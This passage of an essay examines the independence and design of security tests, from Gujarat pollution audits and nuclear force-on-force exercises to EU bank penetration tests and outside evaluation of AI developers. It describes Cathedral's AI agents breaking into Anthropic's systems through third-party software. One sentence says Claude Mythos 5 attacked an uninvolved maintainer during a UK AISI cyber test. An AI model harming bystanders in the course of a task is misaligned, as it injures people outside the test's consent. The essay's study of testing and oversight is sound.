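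Pay affects how much work the testers do. A firm that wins a fixed-price contract with a low bid can afford fewer days of attacking, so it finds less. If it hopes for another contract from the same client, it may also drop a line of attack that annoys the client's staff. Its report can then make the defence look stronger than it is, even if it accurately describes everything the firm did.

The way a client chooses its testers can inflate a result even when the testers are not trying to please it. Suppose five firms of differing skill would honestly report that a bank detects 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of their attacks. If the bank picked one at random, it would get 50 per cent on average. If it tries several and keeps the one that caused the least trouble, it will probably end up with a figure near 70. Harsher firms lose customers, and in time few may be left to hire.

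The information a company gives its testers determines where they look. Its list of systems may omit an old server because nobody remembers it or because the IT department thinks it unimportant. The testers then report truthfully on every system on the list but miss the server, which a criminal can find by scanning the whole network.

A company that controls publication can choose which true results to release. If a defence stops half of all attacks and five teams each try 100, the highest of the five measured success rates for the defence will be about 56 per cent on average, by chance alone. A company that publishes only that result overstates its protection by about six percentage points, even though it has reported the result accurately.

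### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment of these arrangements was on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends the readings to the plant and the regulator. Before the experiment, every plant chose and paid its own auditor.

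The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

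Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. They left one group under the old system and made four changes for the other:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plants no longer paid them.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
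4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the college staff also made surprise re-checks at some plants under the old system. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it. Particulates are the dust and soot from boiler chimneys.

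| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors, but not re-checks, put within the legal limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

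Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters harder that day. Some of the 29-point gap could therefore reflect a real but temporary clean-up, just as guards may be more careful when they know about a test. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because plants in the reformed group had the same notice and more reason to clean up, yet their gap was only 5 points.

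Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often under the reformed system, where plants no longer chose or paid them. This suggests that the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at all the plants they could survey. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, as one would expect, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations. Even so, better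 measurement led plants to pollute less, just as a good red-team test should lead the owner to repair the defence.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began, which suggests this pay helped on its own, but other things may have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues point out that random assignment, proper pay and re-checks support one another. Without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

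Red-team results are harder to re-check than pollution readings because defenders learn from the first attack. An organisation with many similar sites could still assign its testers by lottery and send a second team to a random fifth of the sites.

### The company that guarded and attacked nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees mock attacks on nuclear power plants. Before September 2001, the attackers were police officers or guards from the tested plant or other plants. In trial exercises in 2003, NRC staff found that such attackers did not always attack as well as a credible enemy would. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the agency replaced them.

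The industry wanted little change. Its representatives worried that a single permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers that plants are legally required to be able to defeat. That is a fair objection to a test with legal consequences, but it also meant that the tested companies were trying to influence how good their mock attackers would be.

In December 2003, the NRC's commissioners voted to let the industry supply the mock attackers, under standards set by the NRC. Recruiting about 40 government staff instead would have taken them past their October 2004 deadline. The Department of Energy had offered in writing to provide a permanent attack team, but NRC staff left the offer out of the options paper. One manager said he had mentioned the department in a briefing, but the chairman and two commissioners could not recall hearing of the offer. The inspector general concluded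 that the paper should have included it.

In June 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, chose Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants, and its guards had won the suspect exercise at Y-12. POGO called the choice a "blatant conflict of interest". Time's *Are These Towers Safe?* reports that Congressman Ed Markey compared it to "a take-home exam", and that Wackenhut's attackers had tipped off its guards in 2003. The tip-off claim goes further than the findings of the Energy Department's inspectors, who did not establish who was behind the Y-12 leak.

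The conflict could distort results in two directions. Wackenhut might go easy on its own guards, but it might also attack its competitors' plants harder, which could help it to win their contracts. An NRC manager raised both possibilities soon after the award. The industry then made three commitments:

- The manager of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, and no longer to the head of the division that supplied the guards.
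- Wackenhut would recruit attackers from all plants, including those its competitors guarded.
- No attacker would take part in an exercise at his or her home plant.

The NRC told critics that its commissioners had considered the conflict of interest before letting the industry use its own employees, and had ordered that attackers and guards be kept separate. NRC staff chose the targets, approved the plans of attack and judged the outcome, and NRC contractors followed the attackers throughout. The NRC and the industry also cited Wackenhut's experience in nuclear security, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear plants meet deadline for security improvements* (2004). Wackenhut's officials argued that any security company would have faced the same suspicion. One commissioner said that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had been more open to that suspicion.

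These are reasonable replies, especially the last one. The NRC's control over targets and scoring removed several ways to rig an exercise. But the attack team and the guards still had the same chief executive, whose company earned money from both. The industry's security director admitted having to take the chief executive's word that the new reporting line was real. All three commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. In March 2006, the manager of the attack team moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut. Under any reporting line, a manager who can expect such a move has a reason not to embarrass future colleagues.

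The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation. Its staff watched three exercises and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the plans, and it found that the NRC's monitoring appeared sufficient to detect irregularities. These findings are fairly good evidence against routine, blatant cheating, but much weaker evidence against half-hearted attacks, which an observer could easily mistake for genuine attempts that went badly.

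A second attack team from a company with no guard contracts could have checked for favouritism by repeating exercises at a random sample of plants. If the second team beat Wackenhut's guards more often than Wackenhut's attackers did, but beat other companies' guards no more often, favouritism would be the most likely explanation.

The inspector general also criticised how information about the exercises was handled. The NRC gave the lobby group a six-month schedule of exercises, which the group needed only so that it could pass it on to Wackenhut. An employee on loan to the group from a power company may have told that company the date of an exercise at one of its plants. Plants received ten weeks' notice anyway, so any leak would only have given this one more time to prepare.

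### European rules for banks

European law lets financial firms choose and pay the testers for their threat-led penetration tests, but it limits the choice. The main rules are in *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an article of the European Union's law on digital resilience. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authorities approve, but must hire external testers for every third test. Since tests take place about every three years, a firm that used its own staff whenever possible would face external testers only about once every nine years.

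The European Commission closes two loopholes by counting as internal any team that mixes employees and outsiders, and any testers who work for an IT company in the bank's corporate group. The firm that gathers the threat intelligence must be external. That firm proposes the attack scenarios, and employees might overlook threats they have stopped worrying about. The leader of the bank's control team chooses among these scenarios, but the authority must approve the final intelligence report.

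The ECB expects the official who oversees the test to check that the firm has avoided conflicts of interest before internal testers are approved. The testers can't belong to the team that responds to incidents, and using them must not add a significant risk that the blue team will discover the test. The ECB also recommends adding an experienced outside test manager to any internal team.

Even external testers depend on the bank in some ways. The control team selects them, and the authority can block the contract only if the testers or the bank fail to meet the requirements. They also need at least five references from previous jobs. This screens out beginners, but it gives former clients some influence over who can work, because a firm that has embarrassed its clients may find references harder to get. One company can supply both the intelligence and the attackers if it keeps the two teams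 apart. That resembles Wackenhut's arrangement, although the conflict of interest is much smaller because neither team defends the bank.

Testers cannot publish their results without permission, which is sensible because a report on how to break into a bank would help criminals. But the bank must give the testers' report to the official overseeing the test, and send the authority a summary and a repair plan. The bank therefore can't easily hide a bad result from its regulator, even though its customers may not see it.

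Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates and had to change clients regularly, but these rules didn't prevent most of the false reporting. European bank tests should be less vulnerable, because an official follows each test throughout and there is no pass mark to stay just above. But both systems originally let the tested firm choose its tester. A regulator could go further by keeping a list of approved testers, assigning them by lottery and paying them from a common fund.

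### What outsiders don't know

Independent testers cost more and start out knowing less about the organization than its employees do. In Gujarat, the reformed fee was nearly twice the average price of an audit, although part of the increase paid for work that auditors had been skipping. In a 12-week bank test, outsiders who need three weeks to learn what an employee already knows lose a quarter of their time.

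Insiders can also spread what they learn. NRC staff originally favoured an industry team partly because its members would return to their own plants after two or three years and train the guards there. An outside company takes much of that experience with it when its contract ends.

How much an outsider's ignorance matters depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. A tester who doesn't know the bank's network can realistically play a foreign criminal, who doesn't know it either. Insiders may better represent a dishonest employee, who already knows the network. But an engineer who has walked past an unlocked cabinet for years may no longer notice it. The ECB prefers external testers partly for their fresh view.

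It is also much easier to teach an outside tester about the organization than to make an employee independent. The control team can hand over a network diagram or provide a leg-up in a day, and record what it gave, but it can't remove an employee's interest in keeping a job or staying on good terms with colleagues. The best arrangement for most important tests is therefore an outside team advised by an insider, provided that the outsiders choose the attacks and write the report.

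### External evaluation of AI developers

AI developers know their models far better than anyone else and control almost everything an evaluator needs. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release, switch off its safeguards or read its hidden reasoning. A developer can grant this access to an evaluator it likes and refuse it the next time, without ever asking for a favourable result.

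The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits its signatories to having independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and cases where the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code is voluntary, and the developer chooses the evaluators. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Gujarat's plants were also legally required to get audits and could be closed if they did not. If AI developers can shop around for lenient auditors, the Illinois audits could go wrong as Gujarat's did.

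Access determines which questions an evaluator can answer. Somebody with an ordinary account can test whether a harmful request gets through, but often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. Being unable to see a model's reasoning also limits evaluators, as it did when UK AISI tested GPT-5. An evaluator should therefore list the access it asked for and didn't get, so that readers don't mistake a question it couldn't investigate for a clean result.

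If the developer gives testers special accounts, its staff can see which requests come from evaluators and may exempt those accounts from the usual enforcement. Testers who use ordinary accounts avoid this, but the developer may close their accounts for misuse and may even threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or punish them by suspending their accounts. It suggested that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers.

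Banning companies from suspending researchers' accounts would protect the researchers, but it would also disable a defence they may want to test. When a company closes an account that is extracting dangerous instructions, its safeguards have worked, and the evaluator should record that the attack was caught. An organisation that vouches for researchers could solve this by keeping its list of names secret from the company until after a suspension, then asking the company to restore the account.

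Signatories to the European code also promise not to retaliate against external evaluators, legally or technically, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. One condition is that evaluators follow the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses, but that procedure generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This gives the company time to fix a fault without letting it suppress the finding.

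*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) shows that a developer can limit what an outside evaluator publishes. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

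Anthropic evidently did not suppress every unwelcome conclusion, since METR also said publicly that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The reason for the redactions is plausible too, because details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors. But readers can't check METR's estimate against its evidence or tell whether the redactions removed anything that would embarrass Anthropic. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full version and state whether the published one represents it fairly. European bank supervisors already do something similar when they read reports that the public cannot.

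### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral ran a test on Anthropic that Anthropic had not specifically invited. Anthropic has a bug-bounty programme, a standing offer that lets outsiders look for security flaws and report them under set rules. Cathedral's AI agents found a way into internal systems in under 12 hours, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Washington Post. They got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and staff messages about advanced AI models.

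Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it reached only parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. By its account, Cathedral saw some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations with its models, no code for its AI systems and no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. If so, the "12 hours" covers only the route that worked. The total, which is what would matter to a spy, was several days longer, though that is still not long.

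| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies, which should be a wake-up call | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice | It did not fully follow the bounty rules or truthfully disclose everything it did |

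Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at The Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found a major problem. He thought that every company has difficulty with outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. His view supports Cathedral's claim that there was a serious weakness, and it is compatible with Anthropic's claim that the most valuable material stayed out of reach. Even without the models' weights, staff messages about advanced models could be useful to a competitor or a foreign government.

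The dispute over the rules matters because a bug bounty gives permission only to researchers who follow them. Those who go beyond the rules may lose that permission, and their testing could then be a crime. But the permission offers little protection if the company can interpret its own rules after an embarrassing result. An outside arbitrator with access to both sides' records would be better placed to decide than either party.

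Cathedral was more independent of Anthropic than most evaluators are. Anthropic did not select it, direct its work or control its draft report. But Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and a dramatic break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising. 凤凰网 reports that three federal agencies had recently given it contracts and that investors had valued it at $1.4 billion. Testers with this kind of commercial interest are likely to attack hard, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses, but they may also overstate what they find.

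Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Detecting the intrusion without Cathedral's report matters because a real thief wouldn't have sent one. But Anthropic has a reason to emphasise what its monitoring caught. To judge the defence, an outsider would need to know how long the agents had been inside before the first alert, how much they had copied by then and which of their actions the monitoring missed. Cathedral's agents and Anthropic's systems should both have kept logs, which an independent reviewer could compare.

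## Running a secret test safely, and when to announce one

Cathedral and Anthropic argued after the break-in about what Anthropic's rules had allowed. In a European bank test, the bank, the testers and the authorities settle this in writing before the attack starts. They also agree who can stop the test, because the testers attack systems that customers are using and could crash them, interrupt a service or lose data.

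### Setting up a bank test

A test of a large bank starts with a letter to one person. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the banks that the ECB supervises directly, asks each bank to name a single contact who knows its systems and has enough authority to act. That person later joins the control team. The bank has three months to send the authority a project plan, secure ways to communicate and a code name for the test, and six months to define the scope, which its board approves. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers, such as altering a set of records.

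The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) describes who should be on the control team. The leader needs a mandate to take full control of the test, direct access to senior management and a deputy. The team also includes a few experts on the bank's systems and a senior executive to whom the leader can bring hard decisions in confidence. If a supplier runs some of the systems, one or two of its staff may join. Each extra member could leak the secret, but a team without the right experts might approve an attack that brings down the payments system.

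Members also have to hide this work from their colleagues for about ten months, until the attack is over. The ECB estimates how much time it takes:

| Phase | Length | Leader, hours a week | Each other member, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 weeks | 4–8 | 2–4 |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | 8–16 | 4–8 |
| Planning and carrying out the attack | 14–15 weeks | 10–30 | 8–16 |
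| Closure | 18 weeks | 8–12 | 4–8 |

The leader spends roughly 410 to 950 hours on the test over about 14 months, and the other members spend 250 to 530 hours each. Colleagues may well wonder why a department head is regularly away for two days a week. The ECB recommends that members sign a confidentiality agreement, partly for their own protection.

The authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate. The test manager checks the scope, the choice of testers, the plan of attack and the risk controls, but is not part of the control team or accountable for the result. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. This separation gives the bank less reason to hide weaknesses from the test manager.

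### Limiting the damage

Before the attack, the bank checks that it can restore the systems in scope from backups. The testers must have insurance that covers negligence and misconduct. They may not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt a critical function or attack systems outside the scope. The Commission also requires kill switches that can stop the testers' tools from running outside the scope or dates of the test.

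Defenders can do damage too. A blue team that believes criminals have broken in may shut down critical servers, which could be the right decision in a real attack but would needlessly cut off customers during a test. The control team therefore has to assess the risks of the defenders' response as well as those of the attack.

The control team can manage the risks of a secret test only if it knows what the blue team is doing. At least one control team member should sit near the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, and the bank must make sure the control team hears whenever an employee or supplier detects the testers. The testers also watch the blue team and report any sign that it has noticed them.

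When an alert comes in, the control team can compare it with the testers' log. If the time and machine match, the control team should usually let the blue team carry on, because the response is part of the test. The ECB wants the control team to step in only if the response would harm the business or needlessly involve outsiders, for example if somebody is about to report a crime to the police. The control team's leader then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible.

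If the alert doesn't match the log, the bank may have a real intruder. The leader can suspend the test, and the control team may have to tell the blue team about the test so that the defenders can distinguish the two attacks. If the control team assumed every alert came from the testers, it would keep the defenders from stopping a real attacker. The testers therefore have good reason to report more often than the weekly minimum, and the ECB highly recommends daily contact.

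The testers may also find a weakness too serious to leave open until the test ends. The control team can have it repaired during the test, while trying not to reveal why. The repair may close the testers' best route, but they can record how far they got and continue from there with help from the control team.

### When a defender catches the testers

Suppose an analyst finds the testers' program on an employee's computer six weeks into the attack. This should count as a successful defense by the bank. The control team must then propose a plan to keep the rest of the test secret and get the test manager to approve the plan.

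If an analyst notices the test, the ECB suggests two ways to keep it secret. The control team can tell the blue team a cover story, for instance that the analyst has come across a local penetration test. Or it can order the testers to wait until the alarm dies down and then try a different method. The ECB warns that testers often make the mistake of reusing a method the defenders have already caught.

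A cover story has a drawback that the ECB doesn't discuss. It hides the size of the test, but the blue team still learns that testers are active. If the analysts then watch that part of the network more closely, later catches there will reflect the alerted detection rate, q, more than the unalerted rate, p. They might also dismiss a real intrusion as part of the same penetration test. A pause avoids both problems if the analysts believe they have dealt with a real attacker, but it takes time that the testers may not have.

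If neither approach works, the control team can propose limited purple teaming, in which the testers continue with the blue team's knowledge. The authority must agree first. The change can apply to one attack scenario while the others stay secret. It can take three forms:

- In catch-and-release, the defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers over a dedicated channel. If the testers confirm that it is theirs, the defenders undo the block, for example by reconnecting a computer they had isolated, and the attack resumes.
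- In war gaming, the participants work through a more complex attack to test strategic decisions.
- In a collaborative proof of concept, the two teams try out a particular tool or security measure together.

Time spent this way counts towards the 12-week minimum, but its results shouldn't be combined with the earlier ones. If the blue team caught two of six attack steps before it knew about the test and five of six afterwards, the combined figure of seven out of twelve wouldn't measure how well it detects attacks on an ordinary day or during an announced test.

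### When the authority refuses to recognise a test

The test manager can invalidate a test if somebody compromises its secrecy or safety. The bank then gets no attestation, the certificate that lets authorities in other countries accept the result. The bank can continue the test to learn from it, but the ECB may require a new one.

The rule is aimed at people who give the test away, such as a control team member who warns the head of security. Testers commit no offence if an alert analyst catches them. A control team that suspects a leak must tell the test manager immediately, a duty missing from the proposed American ban on airport tip-offs.

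A leader who learns of a leak has a reason to hide it, because reporting it may lose many months' work and the bank may still get the certificate if the leader keeps quiet. The ECB reduces this incentive by having the test manager warn the bank early and give it a chance to put things right. An authority could go further by promising to treat a leak more leniently if the bank reports it promptly than if the authority discovers it later.

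### Telling the defenders and replaying the attack

Once the attack is over, the control team's leader tells the blue team about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own within ten weeks of the end of the attack, listing which of the testers' steps it detected and the log entries that prove it.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching all the logs for attack steps that left a trace but went undetected, which helps the bank choose the right fix. If a step left no trace, the bank needs to log more. If it left a trace but raised no alarm, the bank may need to connect that system to its monitoring or write a new detection rule. If it raised an alarm that nobody acted on, new software probably won't help.

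Within the same ten weeks, the two teams replay the attack together, step by step. The testers explain what they did and what they could have done with more time, and the defenders explain what they saw and how they responded. They then hold a purple-teaming session on questions the attack left open.

Ideally, the ECB would have the testers remove their back doors and other tools only after these sessions. Waiting preserves evidence for the defenders to study, but a criminal could find and use a back door that stays open for ten weeks. The bank could reduce that risk by cutting the tools off from the internet and changing the stolen passwords straight away.

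The bank then sends the authority a repair plan that gives the cause of every fault, the remedy, who is responsible and what could happen if the bank does nothing.

### Five months without an alarm

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) combines secret and open testing in its SILENTSHIELD assessments. Each begins with a long, unannounced attack that imitates a foreign government's hackers. The testers then work with the defenders. US law lets CISA test a federal agency's systems without that agency's permission, so the agency being tested cannot choose a convenient date or a lenient tester.

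CISA (2024) describes one such assessment, conducted in 2023 at a large, unnamed civilian agency. It lasted about eight months, including three of open collaboration. The defenders did not detect the testers during the roughly five months of secret testing.

The testers first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. They entered a separate part of the network after an employee fell for a phishing email. There they found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts they used had passwords more than eight years old. The testers eventually gained full control of the agency's Windows network and crossed into the systems of other federal organisations.

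After reaching their first objectives, the testers tried to attract the defenders' attention by using a wider and often cruder range of methods. A fault in one of their programs also sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual.

CISA did not run an announced test for comparison, so we can only infer what one would have missed. An announced scan would probably have found the unpatched server and some of the weak passwords. But staff who knew the date might have patched the server beforehand, which would have hidden the three-month delay. They would also have been watching for strange traffic, so the test could not have shown how long an intruder might stay unnoticed on ordinary days.

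In one of the worst findings, the agency took more than two weeks to patch the server, even though CISA had promptly alerted its trusted agents, who knew about the test. It also never investigated the affected machines thoroughly. Meanwhile, somebody published code for exploiting the flaw. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because CISA had told the agency what to fix. CISA also blames bureaucracy and scattered teams, although the trusted agents may have found it hard to press for urgent repairs without giving away the test.

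CISA's assessment of one federal agency followed a connection from that agency into another organisation. CISA notes that testers rarely do this, partly because of who owns the networks and what the testers' contracts allow. CISA had legal authority over the federal systems it entered, but a private firm that took the same route into a client's business partner could be breaking the law, because the client can't give permission on the partner's behalf. The assessment covered only one agency, so it can't show how often federal defenders miss intruders.

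CISA also tests organisations that ask for it. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes one such assessment, of an organisation running critical infrastructure.

### The arrests in Iowa

On 11 September 2019, officers in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, in the county courthouse. The state's Judicial Branch had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, to test the branch's security. The men had written authorisation, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement on behalf of the testers, Diaz (2026) adds that six law enforcement officials had told the men they were free to go before they were arrested.

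The men faced charges of third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. The Judicial Branch confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The testers reply in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that their client had authorised physical tests at five locations. Both accounts could be true if the client agreed to physical tests without considering how the testers would get through a locked door.

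In its first public defence, reproduced in Hanson (2019), Coalfire said that clients hire firms like it to use the same techniques as any attacker. That explains why a tester might want to force a door, but it doesn't establish who can allow that. The county owned the courthouse, while the client was a branch of the state government.

The county attorney dropped the remaining charges, which were for trespass, in January 2020, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the county settled for $600,000 in January 2026. They see the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. The lawsuit ended without a court deciding that question, though a county rarely pays that much if it expects to win easily.

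The test lacked permission from whoever controlled the building. The ECB calls for formal consent when bank testers plan to break into a building. One senior county official, told in confidence and reachable by phone at any hour, could have vouched for the testers without alerting in advance the officers who might respond. The contract should also have listed the methods allowed at each site, such as picking locks or forcing doors.

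### Patients, passengers and volunteers

Some tests have harmed people who had no part in the defence. In December 2022, staff and patients at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, heard over the loudspeakers that armed intruders were in the building. Nobody had told them it was a drill. People hid, staff called the emergency number, and armed police rushed to the hospital. The state later agreed to settle a lawsuit for $13 million.

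The hospital could have learned most of what it needed from an announced drill, such as whether staff knew which doors to lock and where to take the children. A surprise drill would have shown how staff behaved when terrified, but it meant terrifying children who were already ill and sending armed officers to look for a gunman. The drill needed a reviewer from outside the planning team who had medical knowledge and the power to refuse it.

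In January 2010, Slovak police tested sniffer dogs at Poprad airport by hiding real explosives in passengers' luggage without their knowledge. An officer failed to remove one sample, and the passenger flew to Dublin with about 90 grams of explosive. Irish police arrested him a few days later, then released him once they learned what had happened.

The police could have used their own suitcases, as TSA's testers do. The dogs would have had the same scent to find, and a forgotten sample would have stayed with the police. The police also needed a second officer to count the samples out and back in, and a rule that the aircraft could not leave until the two counts matched.

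In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the people who maintain the core of the Linux operating system would notice deliberate security flaws. They submitted flawed changes under false names, and said they had stepped in before any could enter the software. But nobody in the project had agreed to the test, and the maintainers, some of them volunteers, had spent time reviewing sham contributions. In April 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university, and others began rechecking its earlier work. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

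Their question was reasonable, because a spy could also submit flawed changes. The project needed a control team of one or two senior maintainers, who could have given permission, kept the secret and blocked the flawed changes if everyone else missed them. The maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked during UK AISI's cyber test was in a similar position, although nobody had planned to involve them.

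### Frightening emails

Simulated phishing can also do harm. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent its staff and students a test email that falsely reported a case of Ebola on campus. It later apologised for causing panic and for possibly undermining trust in public health messages.

Criminals exploit fear, so a company that tests its staff only with mild messages may overestimate how well they would resist a real attack. But a false health alert frightens people whether or not they click, and some may ignore the next real alert. Somebody outside the security team, in this case a health official, should have read the email before it went out. A message about an expiring password or an unpaid bill can create urgency without making anyone fear for their life.

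The university could also have sent the test to fewer people. With a random sample of 400, the margin of error on the share who click is at most about five percentage points. Sending the email to 10,000 people would reduce that to about one point but expose 25 times as many people to the lure.

### Consent without giving away the date

An employer can ask for consent without spoiling a secret test by telling new staff that it runs unannounced tests and what they may involve, but not when they will happen. Likewise, the pharmacists in the contraceptive study knew that actors would visit, but not who the actors were. This notice may make staff a little more alert, but if it applies all year, they will be just as alert to a real attacker.

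General consent to testing doesn't cover every kind of test. An employee who has agreed to receive fake emails hasn't agreed to be confronted by a man with a gun. Passengers, patients and volunteers usually haven't agreed to any testing, so testers should design attacks that don't depend on them. If an attack must involve an outside organisation, someone with authority there has to give permission.

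### The case for announced tests

An announced test measures how well defenders can do when they are trying. Comparing its results with those of secret tests helps an owner decide what to fix. If guards catch 30 per cent of attackers in secret tests and 90 per cent in announced ones, they have the skill and equipment but don't use them consistently. If they catch 30 per cent in secret tests and 35 per cent in announced ones, closer supervision won't achieve much, and the owner should look at training or equipment instead. The comparison works only if the attacks are equally difficult and the guards don't know who the testers are.

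Announced tests are also better for training, because the testers can explain a missed attack at once and repeat it until the defender can spot it. In a secret test, the defender may not find out about the miss for months. During the open months of SILENTSHIELD, CISA's testers proposed new ways to detect attackers by their behaviour and showed the defenders why their existing alarms had failed. They also distinguished their own activity from other odd events on the network, which might have been signs of a real intruder.

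An announced test is also cheaper, because it needs no cover stories and no control team working in secret for ten months. An organisation that hasn't patched its servers should start with an ordinary scan, because a cheap program can find the missing patches without the expense of a secret attack.

Some tests are too dangerous to run unannounced. Guards with loaded weapons could kill a mock attacker, so mock attacks on nuclear plants have to be announced. The results then show how the guards fight when they are ready. Organisers can preserve some surprise by announcing the date but keeping the target, the route and the number of attackers secret. They can also test the harmless steps separately, such as by sending in an unarmed tester without a badge on an ordinary day to see whether anyone challenges a stranger, provided that a supervisor can call off the guards.

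A manager who reports that guards caught 90 per cent of attackers should still say whether they knew the attackers were coming.

An owner who can afford both kinds of test should normally run the secret one first, as the ECB and CISA do, because defenders learn what to look for from an announced test. The table shows which test suits each common question.

| Question | Suitable test | Who should know beforehand |
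|---|---|---|
| Would we stop a real attacker on an ordinary day? | Repeated secret tests by skilled, independent testers | The control team and anyone needed for safety |
| How long could an intruder go unnoticed? | A secret attack lasting months | The control team |
| How well can our defenders do at their best? | An announced test | Everyone, but not the attackers' plan |
| Do we lack attention or ability? | A secret test, then an announced one of equal difficulty | The control team at first, then everyone |
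| Which known weaknesses do our systems have? | An announced scan or inspection | The IT staff |
| How can we get better at detecting a particular attack? | Purple teaming | Both teams, in full |
| Could armed guards repel an assault? | An announced exercise with a secret target and route | Guards, police and everyone on site |
| Would hospital staff know what to do about a gunman? | An announced drill away from patients | Staff, patients and police |
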